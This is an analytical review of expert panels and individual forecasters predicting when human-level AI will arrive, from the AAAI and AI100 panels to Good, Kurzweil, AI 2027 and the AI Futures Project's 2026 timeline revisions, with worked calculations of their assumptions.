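The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened panels on AI's future in 2009 and 2025. Two reports for the American government came out in 2016 and 2017, AI100 recruited new panels for 2021 and 2026, and a large international group published the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. None of these panels or reports gave a probability that human-level AI would arrive by a particular year, and only the 2016 American report gave even a rough minimum for how long it would take.

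| Year | Who asked | Who answered | What they had to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AAAI | 25 researchers, nearly all in AI | AI's long-term effects, including loss of human control |
| 2016 | The White House | Officials from federal agencies | What the government should do about AI |
| 2017 | US Department of Defense | JASON, a group of independent scientists, many of them physicists | AI research that mattered for defence |
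| 2021 | AI100 | 17 specialists in AI, law, philosophy, psychology and other fields | Twelve standing questions |
| 2025 | AAAI | 25 AI researchers | Where AI research was heading, under 17 topics |
| February 2026 | More than 30 countries and international bodies | Over 100 experts in AI and other fields | The abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| November 2026 | AI100 | 12 specialists, mostly in AI | The same twelve standing questions |

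### Doubts about a singularity, 2009 to 2017

Eric Horvitz commissioned the 2009 panel as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Unlike the first AI100 panel, this one had to address human-level AI directly. AAAI asked it to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including machines that surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of them. The announcement mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. Most of the members met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

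Horvitz and Selman's summary, published that August, gives no dates. They reported that the panel was, overall, sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Members wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which rather weakens the panel's verdict, because it is hard to judge how unlikely an intelligence explosion is without a clear definition.

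"Overall" can also hide a lot of disagreement, since a panel could call itself sceptical overall even if a quarter of its members thought an explosion likely. When AI Impacts asked individual researchers about a version of the argument in 2022 and 2023, the median answer was an "even chance". The two results don't conflict, because AI Impacts asked different people more than a decade later, but the survey answers show a spread of opinion that the panel's summary does not. Horvitz concluded that the questions were too large for a single study, and AI100 traces its origin to that conclusion.

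The American government published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, six weeks after the first AI100 report. It was written by officials on the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. They accepted what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. They used "general AI" to mean a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

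That was probably a fair account of what the officials had heard, but it was too confident as a forecast. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which they mentioned elsewhere in the report, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI and 2040 for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives about a 41% chance of HLMI by 2036, two decades after the report. Someone with that view could say general AI would probably take decades, but not that it would take at least decades.

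The officials also argued that long-term worries should have little influence on current policy, because the right policy was nearly the same whether or not the worries were justified. In their view, the government should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already caused, and pay for long-term research. This argument is sensible as long as there will be time to change course later, so it still depends on the forecast of "decades". The officials did recommend that the government watch for milestones that would show general AI getting closer.

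JASON, a group that has advised the American government on science since 1960, gave a blunter assessment in a report dated January 2017. The Defense Department wanted to know which AI research it should support. JASON described AGI as a small research area that was far more famous among futurists and science-fiction writers than its results deserved. It wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI uninformed at best, and it advised the department to keep its spending on AGI modest.

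JASON treated AGI as a separate specialty and judged it by how many people worked on it and what they had achieved. Its advice was reasonable by that measure. But the general-purpose systems of the 2020s came from deep learning, the mainstream research that JASON had contrasted with AGI and thought was advancing fast. The number of people who called their work AGI was therefore a poor guide to how soon general systems might appear.

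### A standing question about general AI

For its second report, in 2021, AI100 introduced twelve standing questions for every later panel to answer again. One is about the prospects for more general artificial intelligence, so human-level AI became an official topic of the programme. Repeating the question every five years makes changes in the answers easier to see, as AI Impacts' repeated surveys do, but AI100's answers are harder to compare because each panel has different members and answers in prose.

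The 2021 panel, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, wrote that all the leading applications were still narrow. It described progress towards more flexible systems, including language models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. It judged fully general AI to be a long way off but gave no date.

The preface to the panel's report presents the authors as insiders "firmly rooted within the field". Insiders know which results are solid and which are only demonstrations, but these insiders misjudged their own field. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the third report, includes the question of why insiders underestimated how far researchers could get by scaling the transformer. The transformer is the neural-network design behind modern language models, and scaling means training such networks with ever more data and computing power. Google researchers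 had published the design in 2017, and OpenAI had released GPT-3, a very large example, in 2020, so the panel knew about the method and had seen it work.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, selected 24 other researchers for a panel on the future of AI research. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and one of the 17 chapters in its report is about AGI. Outside contributors to that chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Peter Norvig of Google.

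The panel also surveyed the wider community. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from people affiliated mainly with a university and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students. When asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely to succeed in producing AGI.

That is an opinion about a method, and it contains no date. Even a person who expects AGI fairly soon can doubt scaling. Suppose someone gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and, if it doesn't, gives other methods a 40% chance of doing so by then. The total chance of AGI by 2040 is

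0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.52.

This person would be among the 76% even though they think AGI is slightly more likely than not by 2040. The year by which they give AGI a 50% chance would be earlier than the 2047 that AI Impacts reported for HLMI, though the two surveys asked about different kinds of machine.

The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. By early 2025 several companies were selling reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A respondent might see these as another use of the same networks, and so include them among current approaches, or as a new method. A respondent who saw them as a new method could be optimistic about them and still be pessimistic about scaling.

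Another answer in the survey suggests that many respondents thought the missing element was symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. They seem to have been picturing a different kind of machine from the language models of the time. However, 79% of this group said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, so many of them had a professional interest in the answer.

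Respondents chose which parts of the survey to answer. Slightly over 55% of the 475 answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The percentages for ethics and safety imply about 160 respondents, because 58.75% and 49.38% match 94 and 79 people out of 160. If a similar number answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents about 120 people, not the 361 it would represent if all 475 had answered. With 160 respondents, random sampling error would rarely exceed about seven percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger worry, and Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on AI with a body, warned about it in his own results.

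In the same survey, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, according to a note by van der Weij. This preference about what researchers should do does not indicate when respondents expect AGI.

### "Dead end"

Most reporters dropped some part of the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models and treated all 475 people as having answered the question. The Decoder also put language models in its headline. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* confused the 25 panel members with the people they had surveyed and referred to "a panel of hundreds". According to Landymore's headline, most AI researchers thought the tech industry was spending billions on a "dead end".

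The survey question did not use the phrase "dead end", which suggests that progress has stopped and that the method must be abandoned. A method that cannot reach AGI alone could still be a large part of one that does. Live Science wrote that model releases seemed to be stagnating and that some respondents said bottlenecks had kept GPT-5 from ever appearing. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

Panel members encouraged this reading. Stuart Russell told Live Science that since GPT-4 the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive", and that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi said that to get anywhere near AGI, models would have to "truly understand, not just predict". Despite his doubts about scaling, Russell did not think the danger from superintelligence was remote.

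Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP, kept the question's wording nearly intact. But he contrasted the answer with Sam Altman's statement that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" and Dario Amodei's statement that the milestone could come as early as 2026. The academics had answered a question about how AGI might be reached, while the company heads were talking about when. The two groups probably do disagree about timing, but the 76% figure doesn't measure how much.

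### How a panel agrees on a text

A survey team can average answers that contradict each other. A panel has to find sentences that its members will sign.

Usually a small team drafts a chapter, the other members comment, and the draft changes until nobody objects strongly enough to hold it up. For the 2025 report, the whole AAAI panel spoke by video or telephone every month, the team for each chapter held further calls, and everyone met in person for one full day. The more people have to accept a sentence, the harder it is for a bold one to survive. If each of 25 members has a 90% chance of accepting a sentence, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is

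0.9²⁵ ≈ 7%.

If each member would accept a blander sentence with 99% probability, the chance that all of them accept it is about 78%. Members persuade one another and let small disagreements pass, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty of agreeing, but the need for agreement still favors blander sentences.

Forecasts suffer more than most subjects when every panel member must agree on the wording. If one member gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance and another gives it 70%, they can't both sign "AGI is likely by 2040" or "AGI is unlikely by 2040". They can agree on "the timing of AGI is uncertain", so the panel publishes that, though readers would learn much more from the two numbers.

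AI researchers also have their own reasons for caution. Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University recall in the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much. Other computer scientists came to look down on it, and before the rise of deep learning even many machine-learning researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence". The community learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. Researchers therefore risked less by wrongly dismissing human-level AI than by wrongly promising it, which could damage the whole field.

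Some people also dislike dates because they make an outcome sound settled. Russell and Conitzer write that the idea of inevitability may prevent any effective response to AI. The panel behind the third AI100 report has made a similar case in the *Financial Times*, calling the deployment of AI a collective choice, according to Stanford HAI's summary.

All this explains the panels' vague wording better than their confident dismissals. JASON's "uninformed" was hardly a hedge, and neither was the first AI100 panel's remark that superhuman robots were probably impossible. A group can agree on a strong statement if no member believes the opposite, and the members of most panels up to 2017 shared the belief that human-level AI was remote. Their statements sounded cautious because they promised little, but a panel that was cautious about its own knowledge would have written that it did not know.

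### Publishing the disagreement

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it. The participating countries and organisations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They are supposed to summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and where experts disagree, they can report the disagreement instead of looking for wording that everyone accepts.

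The 2026 edition gives no year for human-level AI. Bengio and his colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. Bengio and his colleagues also reported that experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI.

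A range that wide is almost impossible to prove wrong, and a reader who wants a date will learn little from it. But it matters for governments. In 2016 American officials wrote that there was a consensus, and that it left decades to prepare. In 2026 an official international report treated a sharp acceleration within four years as a possibility to plan for, and did not claim that experts agreed on the pace.

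### The third AI100 report

The third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, a member of the 2025 AAAI panel, chaired the twelve authors. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) names Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker among them. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) adds three researchers based in Germany, including Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

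The panel answered the twelve standing questions again. It noted that AGI has no agreed definition. A panel can still make a forecast by choosing a definition, as AI Impacts did with HLMI.

*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all twelve of the report's main points. The first is that scaling has driven the main advances in generative AI since 2021 and is now running into limits on data and computing power. According to Constantin, the panel thinks new high-quality data is running short and the computing power for the largest models costs too much. It expects the next phase to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. For example, engineers can give a trained model more computing power while it works on an answer, instead of using all of it on training.

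Constantin's headline, about scaling "running out of road", is accurate but could suggest that AI is about to stall. The panel wrote that the frontier was shifting. It also wrote that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, that few people had predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace held. The pace can hold as scaling runs out only if other methods make up for what scaling no longer provides. The panel expected researchers to turn to such methods but did not say how likely they were to sustain the pace.

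The panel wrote that dangers "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and it listed cybersecurity among the areas where powerful AI systems might cause real harm. It also described military AI as a transformative force in current wars, a subject the first report had left out because of its focus on a North American city. But the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way," because its effect on the economy did not yet show up in national statistics or company returns.

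The panel was frank about its own limits. "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," it warned.

### What changed and what did not

Many of the same people wrote these reports. Seven members of the 2009 AAAI panel, including Horvitz, Selman, Oren Etzioni and Peter Stone, were also on the 2025 panel. Sheila McIlraith, another 2009 member, now chairs the committee that runs AI100. The reports therefore don't independently confirm each other. The overlap also means that enthusiasts replacing sceptics can't fully explain the change in tone.

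The clearest change is in what panels considered possible. In 2016 a panel that included Stone, Etzioni and Rodney Brooks doubted that superhuman robots were possible. All three were on the AAAI panel nine years later, when Mackworth's chapter on AI with a body stated that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines with human-level performance or beyond. The panel published the chapter, though the other members may not have endorsed every line of it.

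The panels also began to describe general-purpose AI as fact rather than fiction. In 2018 Barbara Grosz and Stone wrote that it remained science fiction. In 2026 Wooldridge said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality". He meant tools that can attempt many kinds of work, not machines that match people at all of it. But Grosz and Stone also had versatile tools in mind, and gave driving and folding laundry as their example.

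Experts still have doubts, but their doubts have changed. In 2009 AAAI's panel questioned whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and in 2016 and 2017 experts emphasized how far away general AI was. By 2025 the best-known objection was that the current method would not produce general AI. People who make this objection usually accept that the goal makes sense and that another method might reach it.

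No panel published a probability curve between 2009 and 2026, though several had members who could have produced one. Russell and Conitzer came close to explaining why when they described the field's dislike of speculation, but they also wrote that some lines of futuristic thought were "no longer being futuristic". AI100's next panel is due in 2031. For its standing question about general AI, the panel could ask each member for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of achieving it, and publish the answers without requiring agreement.

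## Singularist predictions and the arguments behind them

Individual authors have predicted a year for human-level AI since the 1960s, which expert panels have avoided doing. The older predictions rest mainly on two arguments. One is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The other, which Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil developed, is that we can extrapolate from trends in computer prices to find when computers will match the brain's processing power. Newer forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, keep Good's argument but replace the price trends with estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research.

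### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had been Alan Turing's assistant, defined an ultraintelligent machine in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

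*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) and *Scientists in silico?* (2017) both reprint Good's passage calling the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make. Both leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled his late colleague John von Neumann talking about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann was talking about technology in general, not thinking machines.

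*Scientists in silico?* quotes Bertram Bowden, a British computing pioneer, who joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". His point about effort applies only to the first machine. A person takes twenty years to raise and educate, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a finished program in minutes.

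### Does improvement feed on itself?

Good's argument shows that a better designer can make a better design, but not how much better. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points more intelligent, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a simple model for this problem. The speed of improvement equals the design effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. If AI does all the design work, the effort grows with the AI's intelligence, I, and the model becomes

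dI/dt = cI / R,

where R is recalcitrance and c is a constant. If R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate, with no explosion at all. But if R falls as I rises, so that R = 1/I, the solution is

I(t) = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t),

where I₀ is the starting level. This goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(cI₀). No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the model must break down before then, but it shows why someone who thinks improvement gets easier will expect a sudden jump and someone who thinks it gets harder will not.

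Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, would probably be low for machines, since engineers can add hardware and edit software far more easily than they can change a brain. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) disputes this, arguing that much of intelligence is prediction and that a system needs data to learn about the world, which it can't get just by rewriting its own code. The objection is strong in a field like medicine, where trials take years, but much weaker in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check its own work immediately.

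Toby Walsh has collected several other objections, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises and answers. Intelligence may have a physical upper limit, or each gain may be harder to achieve than the last. Nobody knows how to measure intelligence well enough to say that it is exploding. Speed alone may not help, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster still couldn't play chess. The review answers this last objection by arguing that a machine could also have better ways of representing a problem, and that a software copy of a human brain would start at the human level.

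Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also separates speed from intelligence. If simulated people and everything around them ran a thousand times faster, they would notice no difference. People outside would see centuries of history pass in months, although no individual in the simulation would be any cleverer.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues that a machine can never design one more intelligent than itself. Suppose the designer knows its creation's code and knows that everything the creation asserts about mathematics is true. The designer can then work out everything the creation knows, plus something the creation doesn't know, so by the paper's measure the designer is always more intelligent. In a chain of machines designing machines, each would be less intelligent than the one before, and the chain would eventually end. The paper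 allows that a group of designers working together might escape this result. Its assumptions also don't fit modern AI. Engineers who train a neural network have no guarantee that its statements are true, and programmers who were weak Go players have built programs that beat the world's best players.

The critics have good reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, but these arguments don't show that one is unlikely. That depends on how recalcitrance behaves in practice, and for decades nobody had data on it.

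### Moravec's and Vinge's dates

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took a different approach in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He asked how fast a computer must be to do a brain's work and when such a computer would be cheap. He began with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot builders had written programs that did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That gives

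10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

Moravec estimated that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much computation as the retina, or 10¹³ calculations per second. If computers kept getting cheaper at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Ten years later he raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴.

Vernor Vinge combined Good's feedback loop with the hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The intelligence might come from a single computer, a large network, a close link between people and machines, or improvements to the human brain. Vinge called the event a singularity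 because minds cleverer than ours would then make the decisions, and he had found as a novelist that he couldn't write convincingly about such a world.

Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for decades, so he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also explained, more clearly than most people who predict a singularity, how he might turn out to be wrong. Engineers might fail to automate the design of increasingly complicated hardware, in which case computers would stop improving, or they might build very powerful computers that never "woke up".

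### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives the most detailed version of the hardware argument, and its two dates, 2029 and 2045, come from different steps of that argument.

Kurzweil scaled up from computer simulations of small parts of the brain, such as regions that process sound, and got 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole. To be safe he used 10¹⁶. In 2005, $1,000 bought a computer capable of a little over 10⁹. The gap was therefore a factor of about ten million, or

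log₂(10¹⁶ / 10⁹) ≈ 23 doublings.

Kurzweil thought that the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling about once a year. At that rate, a computer at a fixed price would match the computing capacity of the human brain in 2028. His own chart put the date at about 2025, because he also thought the doubling time was getting shorter, and he suggested that specialised chips could bring it forward to around 2020.

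He predicted that human-level AI would arrive a few years later, in 2029, to allow time for developing the software. Brain scans were becoming sharper every year, and he expected scientists to understand how each brain region works by the late 2020s and to copy its methods. His test for human-level AI was the Turing test. In 2002 he had bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass it by 2029. The bet's rules have judges question each candidate for two hours.

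The step to 2045 compares machines with the whole human race. Ten billion brains (Kurzweil rounded up) at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each make 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he projected, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ by itself. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, the new machines of a single year would have

(10¹² / 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵

calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all living people. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he thought a change of that size would transform human life beyond recognition. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept both dates.

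### Where the calculation is weak

The jump to 2045 requires much faster progress than the first step. Rising from 10¹⁶ in 2025 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 20 years, or one every seven months. With one doubling a year from 2005, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2061. If each doubling took two years, even a single brain's worth of computing would cost more than $1,000 until the early 2050s. Small differences in the assumed doubling rate therefore shift Kurzweil's dates by decades.

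Trends of this kind also tend to end. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology reaches its limits, but he points out that computing has already moved past several such limits. Engineers went from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the price of a calculation kept falling through each change. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next. This history is a good answer to people who think progress must stop when transistors can't shrink further, but it is a weaker reason to expect progress to accelerate, since five past successes don't show how long the sixth will take.

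Estimates of the brain's speed differ enormously. Moravec's 1988 figure was 10¹³, while Kurzweil thought a simulation of every detail of every neuron might need 10¹⁹, a million times as much. Kurzweil replies that with exponential growth, even big errors change the date little. An error of a factor of ten shifts it by only 3.3 doublings, or just over three years at one doubling a year. This is correct, but the shift is longer if progress is slower. In his 2024 book he used 10¹⁴ for the brain, a hundred times less than before, and still kept his prediction of 2029, which suggests that by then the date no longer depended much on hardware.

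The most serious objection is that computing speed alone does not produce a mind. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2008, a hundred times Moravec's original figure, but nobody knew how to make them think. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that science faces a "complexity brake". In their view, the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be, so their understanding of it doesn't improve exponentially as hardware does.

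Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit inside the human genome, which contains only about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed. But knowing that the design is compact doesn't help anyone find it. The genome also leaves out most of what an adult knows, which comes from experience. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computation needed to run a mind but mostly ignored the computation needed to train one. A thirty-year-old has lived about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, that person's brain has performed about 10²⁵ calculations. A $1,000 computer that matched the brain's speed would need thirty years to perform as many.

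Singularists were right, however, that cheap hardware would help researchers find the software, a point their critics tended to miss. Kurzweil expected researchers to copy the brain region by region, but those who built modern AI instead ran neural networks, an idea that was already decades old, on far faster computers with far more data. Cheap hardware let them discover which old ideas worked, though it did not supply the software itself.

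### The AI 2027 scenario

By 2025 forecasters could describe the feedback loop inside an AI company instead of imagining it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes it month by month at a fictional American company. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting competition run by RAND.

The scenario starts with AI agents that help programmers and speed up the company's research on better algorithms by about 50%. In early 2027 the company builds an AI that codes better than any human and runs 200,000 copies of it. Research speeds up only fourfold, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. For example, if coding takes three-quarters of the time on a project and AI reduces it to nothing, the remaining quarter still has to be done, so the project goes only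 four times faster.

The feedback loop accelerates sharply once AI also takes over the rest of the research, especially choosing which experiments to run. By September 2027 the fictional company's AI researchers make a year of progress every week, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

Many readers took 2027 as the authors' prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's 50% year when the group started writing. By the time they published, both men had later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each man's 50% years for AGI, defined as AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

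| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts changed even more before 2021. In 2018, his answers on a forecasting website implied a 50% year of about 2070. In early 2020 they implied about 2050, and by that November he was giving 2030 as the point at which people could no longer change the outcome.

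When the AI Futures Project published its January 2026 dates, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its prediction of doom from 2027. The group objected that the newspapers had compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, with no chance before that and the rest spread over later decades. The mode is 2027, even though AGI is 80% likely not to arrive that year, and the median is 2030. The complaint is fair, but the group had put the mode in the title of its report and, as it admits, had not displayed its medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median did move later, by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but this was a smaller delay than the newspapers reported.

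### Three revisions in 2026

The dates then moved earlier. The group publishes a separate forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update relied heavily on time horizons, which are measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from five and a half months to four. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

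Time horizons are awkward for this purpose because nobody knows how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

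5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which ends in May 2028. His lowest plausible figure for the current uplift, 1.04, would lengthen the wait to about 44 months and move the date to spring 2030. That is a smaller change than one might expect for a tool that barely helps anyone. The calculation is more sensitive to the assumption that growth stays exponential for years, and much of the evidence for that came from surveys of Anthropic's own staff.

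The group expected growth to be slightly faster than exponential. Kokotajlo's overall median for the arrival of an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland was very uncertain, giving a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

Less than three months later the group changed its mind more sharply than ever. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By that measure the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*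 that progress on a broader set of measures was at only about 65% of the scenario's pace.

All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of their 50% dates now fall in 2027 and others a little later. Lifland's 50% date had been 2035 in January. AI that can do all white-collar work might still be unable to do manual work such as replacing a pipe, so it may not be HLMI in the strict sense.

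Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several methods. A straight-line projection of how good AI is at choosing experiments gave a superhuman researcher by the third quarter of 2027. A projection of the share of research that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and one based on reported uplift gave mid-2028. These results agree quite well, but many of the inputs come from one company or from METR's report on it, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The group's own model had also failed badly, since even its most aggressive version had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of the failure highly preliminary.

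Some sympathetic readers thought they had gone too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he added that one METR report was a poor reason for such a big change, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements should have persuaded people months earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the best argument against the revision. METR found evidence that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI research will become automated, but doubt that a brilliant AI researcher would quickly become brilliant at everything else, because that requires data from other kinds of work, which may be slow to collect. METR's report has no bearing on this question.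 Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. The argument about data repeats an objection in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, and the 2026 evidence has answered only half of it. Recalcitrance in AI research now looks low enough for AI to speed the work up noticeably, but its level in law, medicine or management is still a guess.

### Dates from company heads and academics

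The heads of the leading AI companies have been predicting early dates for AGI for some years. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. This slightly overstated the prediction of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in March that it would take five to ten years. In July 2025 Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, which can be compared directly with the 50% dates in surveys.

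Sam Altman's statements are harder to compare. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then is December 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had started, though he expected daily life to change gradually. In October 2025 he set a company goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is the most useful of these statements because it specifies both a system and a date, but it is a target, and a company can announce a target it expects to miss.

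Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, but he did not specify a test for either prediction.

Anthropic told the US government in early 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, where it means a system more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company credit for making a prediction at all, tried to make it testable, and estimated about a 6% chance that it would come true.

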